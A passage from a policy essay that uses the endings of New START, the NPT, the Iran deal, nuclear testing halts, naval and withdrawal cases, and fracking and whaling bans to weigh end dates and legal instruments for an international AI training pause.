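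In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks must include France and Britain. Russia stopped sharing data about its weapons, and the United States responded in kind. Inspectors had not visited either country's bases since the pandemic began in 2020, so the treaty had lost most of its verification years before its limits expired. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

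In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had also discussed a six-month understanding. Neither plan led to an agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A second binding extension would have required a new agreement and probably a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

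American officials had reasons to want a different agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China's arsenal had grown quickly since 2010, and New START did not cover Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons. Koremenos thinks end dates help governments deal with these kinds of change by giving them a set time to renegotiate. But New START's end date only removed the old treaty. In January, Trump had told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would rather make a better agreement, as quoted in the Consistent Life Network's *A Tragedy for the World*. By December, negotiations on a better agreement had not begun.

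The end of START I in December 2009 had been much less worrying. Diplomats were already well into talks on New START, both presidents promised to act in the spirit of the old treaty, and they signed the new one four months later.

After the 2026 expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Nobody can inspect Russian missiles to check that it does. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described a Russian build-up as a possibility, and estimated that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles and bombers. It also noted that France, Britain and the United States had decided to enlarge their arsenals, partly because of Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine.

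The American position is mixed. Congress provided $62 million in 2025 to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, with work allowed from March 2026. In July, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored weapons and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. A month later the Pentagon was planning to rely more on short-range weapons, which might reduce the case for a larger long-range force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

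In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*) and announced no negotiations on limits. One mildly hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

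### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The 25-year term that America's allies had won in the NPT was due to end in 1995. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty itself would expire in 1995, and Nigeria's representative said much the same. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), Graham argued that they were wrong, because the text let members choose only how long to extend the treaty. If members boycotted the required conference or could not agree, he concluded, the treaty would continue. As general counsel of the American arms control agency, he had an interest in that reading.

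Much therefore depended on what members chose as the new default. Opponents of a permanent treaty wanted to keep up the pressure on the nuclear powers, which had promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament. Onderco lists three alternatives that they considered:

- Under a "green-light" rolling extension, the treaty would continue into each new period only if members voted for it.
- Under a "red-light" rolling extension, it would continue unless members voted to stop it.
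- Under a conditional extension, it would continue only if the nuclear powers took agreed steps.

By the final decision in May 1995, more than 100 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 178 members had signed a proposal to extend it indefinitely, so opponents knew they would lose a vote. They bargained for promises instead, and the conference adopted the extension without a vote. The nuclear powers agreed to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, to seek a ban on making material for bombs, and to make systematic efforts to reduce their arsenals. Members also agreed to hold more thorough reviews every five years. To win over Arab governments, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

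Diplomats finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect. Governments have not agreed a ban on making bomb material, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-free zone. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that they gave up their only leverage in 1995. They can criticise the nuclear powers at each review, but they can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty run out.

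The latest review, in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, gave them more grounds for complaint. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts of a final statement, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Inter Press Service reported that the last draft weakened much of the language about the nuclear powers' duties. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, called it "very modest", although it would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995. Members still could not agree on it. The immediate obstacle was apparently a dispute between the United States and Iran over references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Press Release: States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament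 looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

Three NPT reviews in a row have now failed, which Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* had never happened before. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Yet the treaty remains in force for its 191 members. If in 1995 they had chosen five-year extensions that each needed a vote, they would have had to vote on the treaty's survival in 2026, during a crisis over Iran. They might well have renewed it, since an extension needed only a majority, while a review's final statement in practice needs everyone's consent. But they would have risked the whole treaty every five years to keep their leverage.

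It is hard to say how much that leverage was worth. The nuclear powers made promises in 1995, when they wanted votes, and resisted new commitments in 2026, when they did not need votes, which is some evidence for the complaint. But most countries without nuclear weapons rely on the treaty to stop their neighbours from building them, so a threat to end it may never have been very believable. Countries without frontier AI companies could face the same choice over an AI treaty. If they agreed to make it permanent in exchange for a share of AI's benefits, they would be wise to secure the benefits, or at least a binding schedule for them, before giving up the end date.

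### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or, at higher concentrations, material for bombs. The powers lifted sanctions in return. Most of the limits on Iran had end dates, spread over many years.

| Restriction | Planned end |
|---|---|
| UN embargo on conventional arms | October 2020 |
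| UN restrictions on missile technology | October 2023 |
| Procedure for restoring UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| Main cap on working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | January 2026 |
| Caps on the level of enrichment (3.67 per cent) and the uranium stockpile (300 kg) | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | After 25 years |
| Iran's promise never to build nuclear weapons | None |

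Opponents said the deal only postponed the problem, because once the caps ended, Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry with an economy that had recovered from sanctions. Barack Obama, whose government negotiated the deal, admitted part of this when he told NPR in April 2015 that after 13 to 15 years, Iran might need almost no time to make enough material for a bomb. One reason was that Iran could do some research on better centrifuges while the deal was in force. An AI halt that allowed small experiments would have the same weakness.

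Supporters replied that the deal gained valuable time. It would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors would learn far more about the programme, and a president in 2031 could still impose sanctions or use force, with better information than Obama had. Supporters also argued that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits on enrichment, so the alternative was probably no deal.

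Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, calling its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". Iran kept to the enrichment limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons and almost ten years before the 3.67 per cent cap would have ended. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The deal had kept Iran within the enrichment limits for about three and a half years, which supports the claim that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Nobody can know what Iran would have done when the cap ended in 2031. But a government that rejects a halt because it will expire should have a plan for the years the halt would have covered. The American plan was to use sanctions to force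 Iran into a stricter deal, and it did not work.

The deal also included a way around Russia's veto at the UN Security Council. If one of the participating governments reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain or France alone could bring the sanctions back, a deliberate use of Caron's reverse veto.

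The procedure was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started it on 28 August, after offering to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors and returned to talks. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China say they are invalid. The deadline forced the Europeans to act instead of keeping the threat in reserve, even though Iran's programme was in ruins and diplomacy had barely restarted.

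A similar clause could protect an AI treaty from deadlock. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to a signatory could return automatically after a serious violation, unless the other signatories voted to keep it suspended. The clause would be most useful if it lasted as long as the treaty's limits. The Iran deal's clause was due to expire more than five years before the deal's cap on enrichment.

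### Two halts to nuclear testing

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union stopped a few days later. President Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of 1959, then announced that the country was free to test again but would give notice first. From 1960 the halt had no end date, exit condition or inspections, and it continued only because neither side had yet chosen to resume testing.

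On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested a bomb two days later and more than 50 in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. Soviet scientists had clearly prepared while the testing halt was in force. The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks, but needed almost eight months to begin a major series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

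The American halt to nuclear testing that began in 1992 has lasted far longer. Congress banned tests for nine months, until July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 tests over the next three years, mainly to check that weapons were safe and reliable. It barred any further tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton conducted none of the 15 permitted tests. He extended the halt several times, and in 1995 he said it would continue until a test ban treaty took effect.

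India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the exit condition in the 1992 law and ended the legal ban on American tests. This made little difference, because presidents preferred to continue the halt and none resumed testing. By then the government was paying its weapons laboratories to maintain old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, so it could manage without tests. It had also carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than any other country, and a worldwide halt preserved that advantage.

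AI companies would have much less reason than weapons laboratories to prefer continuing a pause. A weapons laboratory could do most of its job without testing, but a company that sells the best model would soon lose customers if rivals resumed training and it did not. A pause might last longer if companies could still earn well from existing models.

A condition can keep a halt from starting, as it has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty would permanently ban all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Iran. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

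The drafters wanted to make sure that no important country stayed outside the treaty, but by requiring all 44 states to ratify, they allowed any one of them to keep it from taking effect. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁴). The drafters could have added a backstop date, after which the ban would bind the states that had ratified it.

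The treaty has probably helped limit nuclear testing even though it has no legal force. Its organisation runs more than 300 stations to detect nuclear explosions, and North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

That restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin, who had said Russia would test only if the United States did, then asked officials for proposals on preparing for possible tests. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denies. The Arms Control Association reported that American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the accusations. Neither the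 United States nor Russia appears to have resumed explosive tests. But the American halt now depends on one president's decision, and both governments say their restraint depends on what other countries do.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their battleships. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and Japan accepted a total tonnage three-fifths of Britain's or America's. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936. If no member gave notice to end it two years before that date, it would continue until two years after one did. One country's notice would end the treaty for everyone, and all the members would have to hold a conference within a year of the treaty's end.

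Japan, whose navy resented its lower limit, gave notice in December 1934. The two-year notice period clearly warned the others but also gave everyone time to prepare. Japanese designers were soon working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. AI companies could prepare for the end of a halt in the same way.

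The treaty did not require its members to hold a conference until after it had ended, which would have been too late to save it. They did meet earlier, in London, but Japan walked out. An AI treaty should require such a meeting soon after a member gives notice, while the limits still apply.

### How quickly could AI developers exploit a lapse?

The British battleships took almost four years to join the fleet, so rivals had time to respond. Nuclear forces can grow much faster, and AI developers who already had enough chips could probably train a stronger model within months. The estimates for warheads come from the Federation of American Scientists, and those for data centres from Finke.

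| What someone could do after a lapse | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Build a battleship in the 1930s | About four years |
| Refill 50 empty American missile silos | Probably several years |
| Add 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines | Many months |
| Load stored weapons onto American bombers | Days or weeks |
| Train a stronger AI model on existing chips | Weeks or months |
| Build a large new data centre, then train the model | 4 to 12 months, plus the training |

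AI therefore falls within the range for nuclear weapons, so its speed alone doesn't make a lapse more dangerous, but the gain from moving first might. If Russia loaded several hundred more warheads, the United States could still destroy Russia with the ones it had, and could add more of its own. That is probably one reason neither country rushed to exceed the old limits in 2009 or early 2026. But a company that trained a much stronger AI model could use it to speed up its research and pull further ahead. Its rivals would know this, so they would have good reason to restart training at once, even if they would all prefer to wait.

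A gap between treaties that was harmless in nuclear arms control could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose a company already has its chips and each training run takes three months. In a gap of 14 months, like the one after START I, it could complete four runs in a row, with each model helping to develop the next. If it first had to spend four months building a data centre, it could still complete three. Governments have destroyed extra battleships and removed warheads under new treaties, but they could not undo what AI developers had learned during a gap.

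Companies would also need less secret preparation to resume training than the Soviet Union needed to resume nuclear testing in 1961, because the chips that serve customers during a halt can often train a new model after it. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a model.

New START limited each side to 800 launchers, including empty ones, so that neither could keep hundreds in reserve and fill them quickly. An AI treaty could likewise cap the number of advanced chips in each data centre, or require companies to keep them in separate groups that cannot easily train one model together. If the treaty lapsed, the other signatories would then have some months to react before anyone could finish a large training run. Companies would object that such a cap also limits how many customers they can serve with models that everyone agrees are safe.

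## Which design better survives a change of government?

Joe Biden extended New START two weeks after becoming president, and Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in the second year of his first term. An AI pause that had to last a decade would face at least two American presidential elections, and some of the winners would probably want to end it. Whether they could do so would depend on two features that people often confuse: the end clause, which determines whether the pause continues if nobody acts, and the legal instrument, which determines who must agree to any change.

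In the United States, a halt could be an executive order, a statute or a treaty. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. A statute is an ordinary law, which only another law can repeal. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents have repeatedly left treaties without asking the Senate. Any of the three could include an end date. A new president could therefore cancel a "permanent" halt made by executive order within hours of inauguration, while a ten-year statute might outlast two presidents who opposed it.

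### An example with three elections

The earlier example with three veto players covered a single vote. Suppose instead that a halt is already in force and that three elections follow. Each produces one of four governments, all equally likely:

- The president and both chambers of Congress favour the halt.
- The president and both chambers oppose it.
- The government is divided, and the president favours the halt.
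- The government is divided, and the president opposes it.

Suppose also that a united government always gets what it wants, that a divided one can neither renew nor repeal a statute, and that no election affects the next.

| Form of the halt | What keeps it alive? | Chance of surviving all three elections |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended statute | No government united against it | (3/4)³ = 42% |
| Statute due for renewal only after the third election | No government united against it after the first two, then one united in favour | (3/4)² × 1/4 = 14% |
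| Executive order | A president in favour each time | (1/2)³ = 12.5% |
| Statute due for renewal after every election | A government united in favour each time | (1/4)³ = 1.6% |

An end date would make almost no difference to the executive order, because the same person decides whether to renew it and whether to revoke it. It would make a large difference to the statute, because several people have to agree to renew or repeal it. Moving an open-ended halt from an executive order into a statute more than triples its chance of surviving. But if Congress had to renew the statute after every election, the halt would be safer as an executive order.

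Changing the election odds alone could not put a renewable statute ahead of an open-ended one, because any government that would renew the halt would also decline to repeal it. The rest of the ranking is less certain. Divided governments sometimes renew laws, as they did with Section 702 in 2012 and 2024. If they renewed the halt more than half the time, the statute due for renewal after every election would rank above the executive order. If they always renewed it, that statute would survive as often as the open-ended one. The executive order would rank above the statute with one late renewal if the president favoured the halt in 55 per cent of divided governments instead of half.

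A party that controls the White House and Congress also rarely has the 60 senators it needs to pass most bills. If governments united against the halt failed to repeal it half the time, the open-ended statute would have a 67 per cent chance of surviving. The 60-vote requirement would make renewals harder, however. Real elections are also not independent of one another. If every later election repeated the first result, the chance of survival would be 75 per cent for the open-ended statute, 50 per cent for the executive order and 25 per cent for either statute that needed renewal.

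The percentages are for a halt that is already law, so the ranking could also reverse if an end date made the halt much easier to pass. Congress would have to be three times as likely to pass the version with one late renewal, or 27 times as likely to pass the version with three. Fagan and Bilgel's figures for temporary bills, 1.6 to 2.6 times, are below both. Surviving a change of government is also an advantage only while stronger AI remains dangerous.

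### Treaties that one president could leave

Unlimited duration does not guarantee that a treaty will last. Since 2001 the United States has left three arms control treaties that had no end date, each time on a president's decision.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush, who wanted to build such defences, announced in December 2001 that the country would leave. Thirty-two members of Congress sued, but a federal court dismissed the case, calling the power to end a treaty a political question that courts cannot resolve, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

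Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. Trump's first administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew in August 2019. Congress had wanted to bring Russia back into compliance, and in 2017 it had passed the INF Treaty Preservation Act. Defense One (2019) took this as a clear sign that Congress opposed withdrawal, but Trump claimed the authority to leave without consulting Congress.

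Members of the Open Skies Treaty may fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress ordered the president to give it 120 days' warning before telling the other members that the United States was leaving. Trump told them in 2020 without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, then argued that Congress could not restrict a president's decision to leave a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted reports that two cabinet secretaries had agreed on the exit without the usual consultation among agencies.

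These treaties still lasted longer than the example would suggest. The ABM and INF treaties each survived three changes of party in the White House before a president ended it after the fourth. In the example, a halt that one president can end survives three elections only one time in eight. Real presidents often leave an inherited treaty alone, especially once both parties are used to it. American officials also blamed Russian violations for the INF and Open Skies exits, so a change of government was not the only cause. An AI treaty might have less time to become familiar, since companies would lobby each new president to leave.

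Republicans and Democrats never settled their disagreement over the Paris climate agreement. Barack Obama joined it without a Senate vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The first exit was slow because members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States was still a member when he lost the 2020 election. It was outside the agreement for less than four months before Biden rejoined. By Trump's second term the three-year restriction had long expired, so leaving took only one year.

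An AI treaty could use the same device. Under the four months' notice that Finke recommends, a president who took office on 20 January and could point to an extraordinary event would be free of the limits by late May. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, withdrawal would take until the following January. If no country could give notice in the first five years, the treaty would legally bind the winner of at least one presidential election for part of a term.

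In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. No other country has left it. Nevitt and Patel think a president who took office in 2029 could rejoin both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote.

In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from the NATO treaty without the approval of the Senate or an Act of Congress. This appears to be the first ban of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). If a president defied it, courts might be more willing to hear a challenge than they were in 2002, because the Supreme Court has since ruled that judges can settle a dispute in which a president acts against a statute. But whoever sued would have to show that the withdrawal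 had injured them in particular, and members of Congress have often failed to do that in foreign policy cases.

Congress also added a rule that the president must give 180 days' notice. Brookings' *Envisioning the legal fight over NATO withdrawal* describes a discussion in which several participants doubted that the executive branch would treat the rule as binding, given what happened with Open Skies. If a ban on leaving an AI treaty held up in court, leaving the treaty would be about as hard for the United States as repealing an open-ended statute. In the example, that would raise the chance of survival from 12.5 to 42 per cent. Congress could also protect the halt by writing the limits on training into an ordinary statute. American companies, but not foreign ones, would then have to obey the limits even after a president had left the treaty.

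### Halts that ministers or presidents could lift alone

England's halt on fracking had an exit condition but weak legal backing. Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to release gas, which can cause small earthquakes. In August 2019 the company at England's only active site stopped work after a tremor of magnitude 1.55, above the government's threshold of 0.5. That November, ministers announced that they would not allow fracking to proceed. According to the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*, they relied on a regulator's finding that current technology could not accurately predict the tremors. The halt would continue until someone provided "compelling new evidence", Power Technology reported. Parliament did not pass a law, so the only thing stopping fracking was that ministers refused to give consent.

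Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe. On 22 September her government lifted the halt on fracking to improve energy security, according to DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022). The evidence about earthquakes had hardly improved. Even the industry's trade body, UKOOG (2022), which welcomed the decision, acknowledged that a new geological review had called for more data. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, argued that it was in the national interest for people near the sites to "tolerate a higher degree of risk and disturbance", according to DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022). The government had decided to accept more risk rather than insist on the evidence its predecessor had demanded.

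Truss's government soon collapsed. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, signalled on his second day in office that the halt would return. On 27 October, 35 days after it was lifted, his business secretary, Grant Shapps, restored it, citing the party's 2019 manifesto (Shapps, 2022). Truss and Sunak led the same party in the same parliament, so the halt was lifted and restored without an election.

The Labour government, which took office in 2024, plans to ban fracking by statute, so that a later government would need an Act of Parliament to resume it (Envirotec, *Observers respond to Labour's fracking announcement*, 2025). Reform UK, a rival party, has said it would bring fracking back (BBC, *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently*, 2025). In May 2026 the government announced that its Energy Independence Bill would include the ban (Cooper, *North Sea license and onshore fracking bans to be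 enshrined*, 2026). A statute gives less protection in Britain than in the United States, because the party that runs the ministries usually controls the House of Commons too. But repeal would normally take months, whereas Rees-Mogg needed only a written statement.

A new government could do the same to a condition-based AI halt if it could choose who judges the condition. Suppose Congress passed an open-ended statute that let the head of a federal AI department certify that models were controllable. A president who opposed the halt could appoint someone willing to certify them, and the statute would then be no more durable than an executive order. California's law on nuclear plants is harder to get around, because the legislature can reject the energy commission's finding.

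The closest American precedent in AI is an executive order that Biden issued in October 2023, which lasted less than 15 months. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It did not halt any development, and it had no end date. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

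Most executive orders fare better, and presidents have revoked only about a quarter of them. But as Thrower (2017) points out in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, later administrations can easily change them. Many of the orders left in place are probably too minor to fight over. A president would be far more tempted to revoke one that stopped companies from improving their main product.

### How long do inherited commitments last?

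In the example, an open-ended statute is safe unless a united government opposes it. Research on American spending programmes suggests this is somewhat optimistic. *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examined all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress often cut, altered or abolished them, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress did so more often after control of it passed from one party to the other. Many programmes ended in Ronald Reagan's first year as president, for instance.

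Congress can end a spending programme by not renewing its funding. A ban on large training runs would remain law without funding, though its inspectors would still need a budget.

The best-known comparison of legal instruments for international agreements is Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which studies 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Some were treaties, which needed two-thirds of the Senate. Others were executive agreements, including a kind that needs only simple majorities in both chambers. Nyarko used survival analysis to compare how long they lasted, counting an agreement as ended when it dropped out of the government's yearly list of treaties in force. Treaties lasted longer. Nyarko thinks this is because a president has to put in more political effort to get a treaty through the Senate, so choosing one signals a more serious commitment.

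Koremenos objected that he had ignored how long the governments meant each agreement to last. An agreement that expires on schedule also drops off the list, although nobody has broken it. She compares counting that as a failure to counting the end of a successful medical treatment as one. Among the 76 agreements in her own sample involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a finite term. The countries had also made more of the executive agreements under high uncertainty, when her theory favours finite terms.

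One of Koremenos's examples is a series of four agreements between 1957 and 1967 under which the United States supplied farm goods to Taiwan. The two governments changed the list of goods and the amounts each time. Nyarko's method would count such a series as several short-lived agreements, but she sees a single lasting partnership.

Her objection is serious for anyone using Nyarko's result to choose a legal instrument. Treaties may have lasted longer than executive agreements partly because they less often included an end date. The instrument may still matter, since a two-thirds vote might discourage later governments from leaving. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare treaties and executive agreements with the same intended duration and record whether each ended on schedule or because a new government abandoned it.

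### Negotiating before an election

The date of signing can also matter. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a government that negotiates with a foreign one while facing an election at home. The foreign government offers concessions in return for cooperation. The winner of the election inherits those terms and can keep them, try to renegotiate or walk away.

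Voters in the model look ahead, so if the inherited terms are poor, they have reason to elect a party that dislikes the agreement, because its threat to leave is believable and may win more concessions. If the terms are good, voters prefer a party that will preserve them. A foreign government that wants the agreement to last can therefore help a friendly incumbent by offering generous terms before the election.

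Buisseret and Bernhardt find that an approaching election makes a deal more likely if the incumbent is relatively friendly to it. The two governments may even sign an agreement whose immediate costs exceed its benefits. If the incumbent is relatively hostile, an approaching election makes a deal less likely, because voters might replace the incumbent with a friendlier party to protect a good deal. A hostile government may therefore refuse to sign shortly before an election even if both countries would gain.

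For an AI halt, this suggests that a president who favours one should try to sign before the election rather than wait for a second term. China might offer to accept more intrusive inspections, for example, to help that president win and to give any successor less reason to leave. This prediction comes from theory and depends on voters caring about an AI treaty. The two economists cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund demands milder labour reforms for loans it negotiates within six months of an election. But elections can also weaken agreements. *Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher, 2024) models environmental treaties and finds that the need to win votes often forces a green government to moderate its ambitions.

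Buisseret and Bernhardt also assume that the old terms stay in place if the new government fails to renegotiate them, as they would under an open-ended treaty. If the treaty expired soon after the election, the winner could end it by doing nothing, and good terms would offer less protection. An end date would work better well before an election, while the government that signed the treaty could still renew it.

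### Would fresh consent make a halt harder to break?

Supporters of end dates can reply that a halt may remain in law while governments ignore it. A president who inherits an open-ended halt never agreed to it, and might refuse to enforce it or withdraw without notice. If each new government has to renew the halt, the government enforcing it will always be one that agreed to it.

Koremenos argues that a finite term can make a promise more believable, because governments have an interest in keeping terms they can soon renegotiate, as with the coffee quotas. Finke likewise warns that a government is more likely to violate an AI agreement if it has too little freedom to leave. Consent given long ago can also carry little weight in court. Nevitt and Patel expect government lawyers to dismiss the Senate's 1992 vote on the climate convention as history rather than evidence of what Congress wants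 now.

Past agreements offer less support for this argument. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal partly because its limits had end dates. Russia suspended its participation in New START two years after agreeing to extend it. Biden recommitted the United States to the Paris Agreement in 2021, but the next president withdrew. Renewing a pause shows that the current government supports it, but gives other countries little evidence that the next government will.

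Still, the argument could be right about a halt with broad support. If presidents who oppose an open-ended statute never enforce it, while every government that renews a halt does enforce it, the open-ended halt would work without interruption through the same three elections only 12.5 per cent of the time. A halt that needed renewal after each election would match that if divided governments renewed it half the time, and would reach 27 per cent if they renewed it 80 per cent of the time.

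Divided governments would renew a halt that often only if both parties wanted it, or if its supporters could keep attaching it to bills that Congress had to pass. If one party adopted the halt over the other's objections, Congress would rarely agree to renew it after the government changed. In that case, the halt's supporters would have better odds with an open-ended statute, even if some presidents refused to enforce it.

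## Can an end date and conditions be combined?

A law or treaty can contain both a date and conditions. The date can be the deadline for a review, the day the halt renews automatically, the latest day to which an unmet condition can extend the halt, or the earliest day on which a met condition can end it. Amodei's waiting period is a simple combination that ends on a set day unless an agency extends it. Governments have used more elaborate combinations for whales, Arctic fish and Antarctic minerals, and the European Commission proposed one for rules on AI.

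### A review date without an expiry: commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member governments regulate whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. The ban began with the 1985/86 open-sea season and the 1986 coastal season, and it applied to every season "thereafter". In the same paragraph of the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, the members promised to keep the ban under review. They were to assess its effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider changing it, but the ban is still in force.

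The 1990 deadline applied only to the assessment. The paragraph would not have restored whaling if the assessment was late, or even if it found that whales were plentiful. Raising a catch limit requires a three-quarters majority, according to the California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010), so if 40 governments vote, 11 can keep the ban in place. If the ban had instead expired in 1990 unless three-quarters of members renewed it, 11 supporters of whaling could have ended it.

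Members of the International Whaling Commission met in the Netherlands in July 1990 and did not change the ban. The amendments they adopted included moving the dates in the catch tables forward to the next season, according to the Commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990).

Scientists eventually produced something like an exit test. In 1994 the members accepted a method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from each stock, but they never agreed on the inspections and other rules they wanted in place before using it. The California Coastal Commission notes that the campaign behind the 1982 vote had grown out of public outrage at the slaughter, and some governments had also come to oppose killing whales for profit, however many there were. Swiss legislators likewise kept their moratorium on modified crops after researchers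 had found no harm from the plants.

Governments that wanted to hunt whales avoided the ban in other ways. Under the 1946 treaty, a member that objects to a new rule in time does not have to follow it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 and Japan did so in stages by 1988, but Norway and Russia kept theirs. In 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

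The ban could survive these exits because one country's whaling does not force others to start. An AI halt probably could not, because if China or the United States could opt out by objecting, the other would have little reason to stay in. A drafter who copies the review clause should leave out the right to object.

### Automatic renewal: fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

Until recently, ice covered the middle of the Arctic Ocean all year and made fishing there impossible. In October 2018, as the ice retreated, nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement not to let their vessels fish there commercially without international rules. The chair of the talks said nobody was known to have fished commercially in the area, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. That must have made the halt much easier to accept than an AI pause, which would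 require companies to give up something they are already doing.

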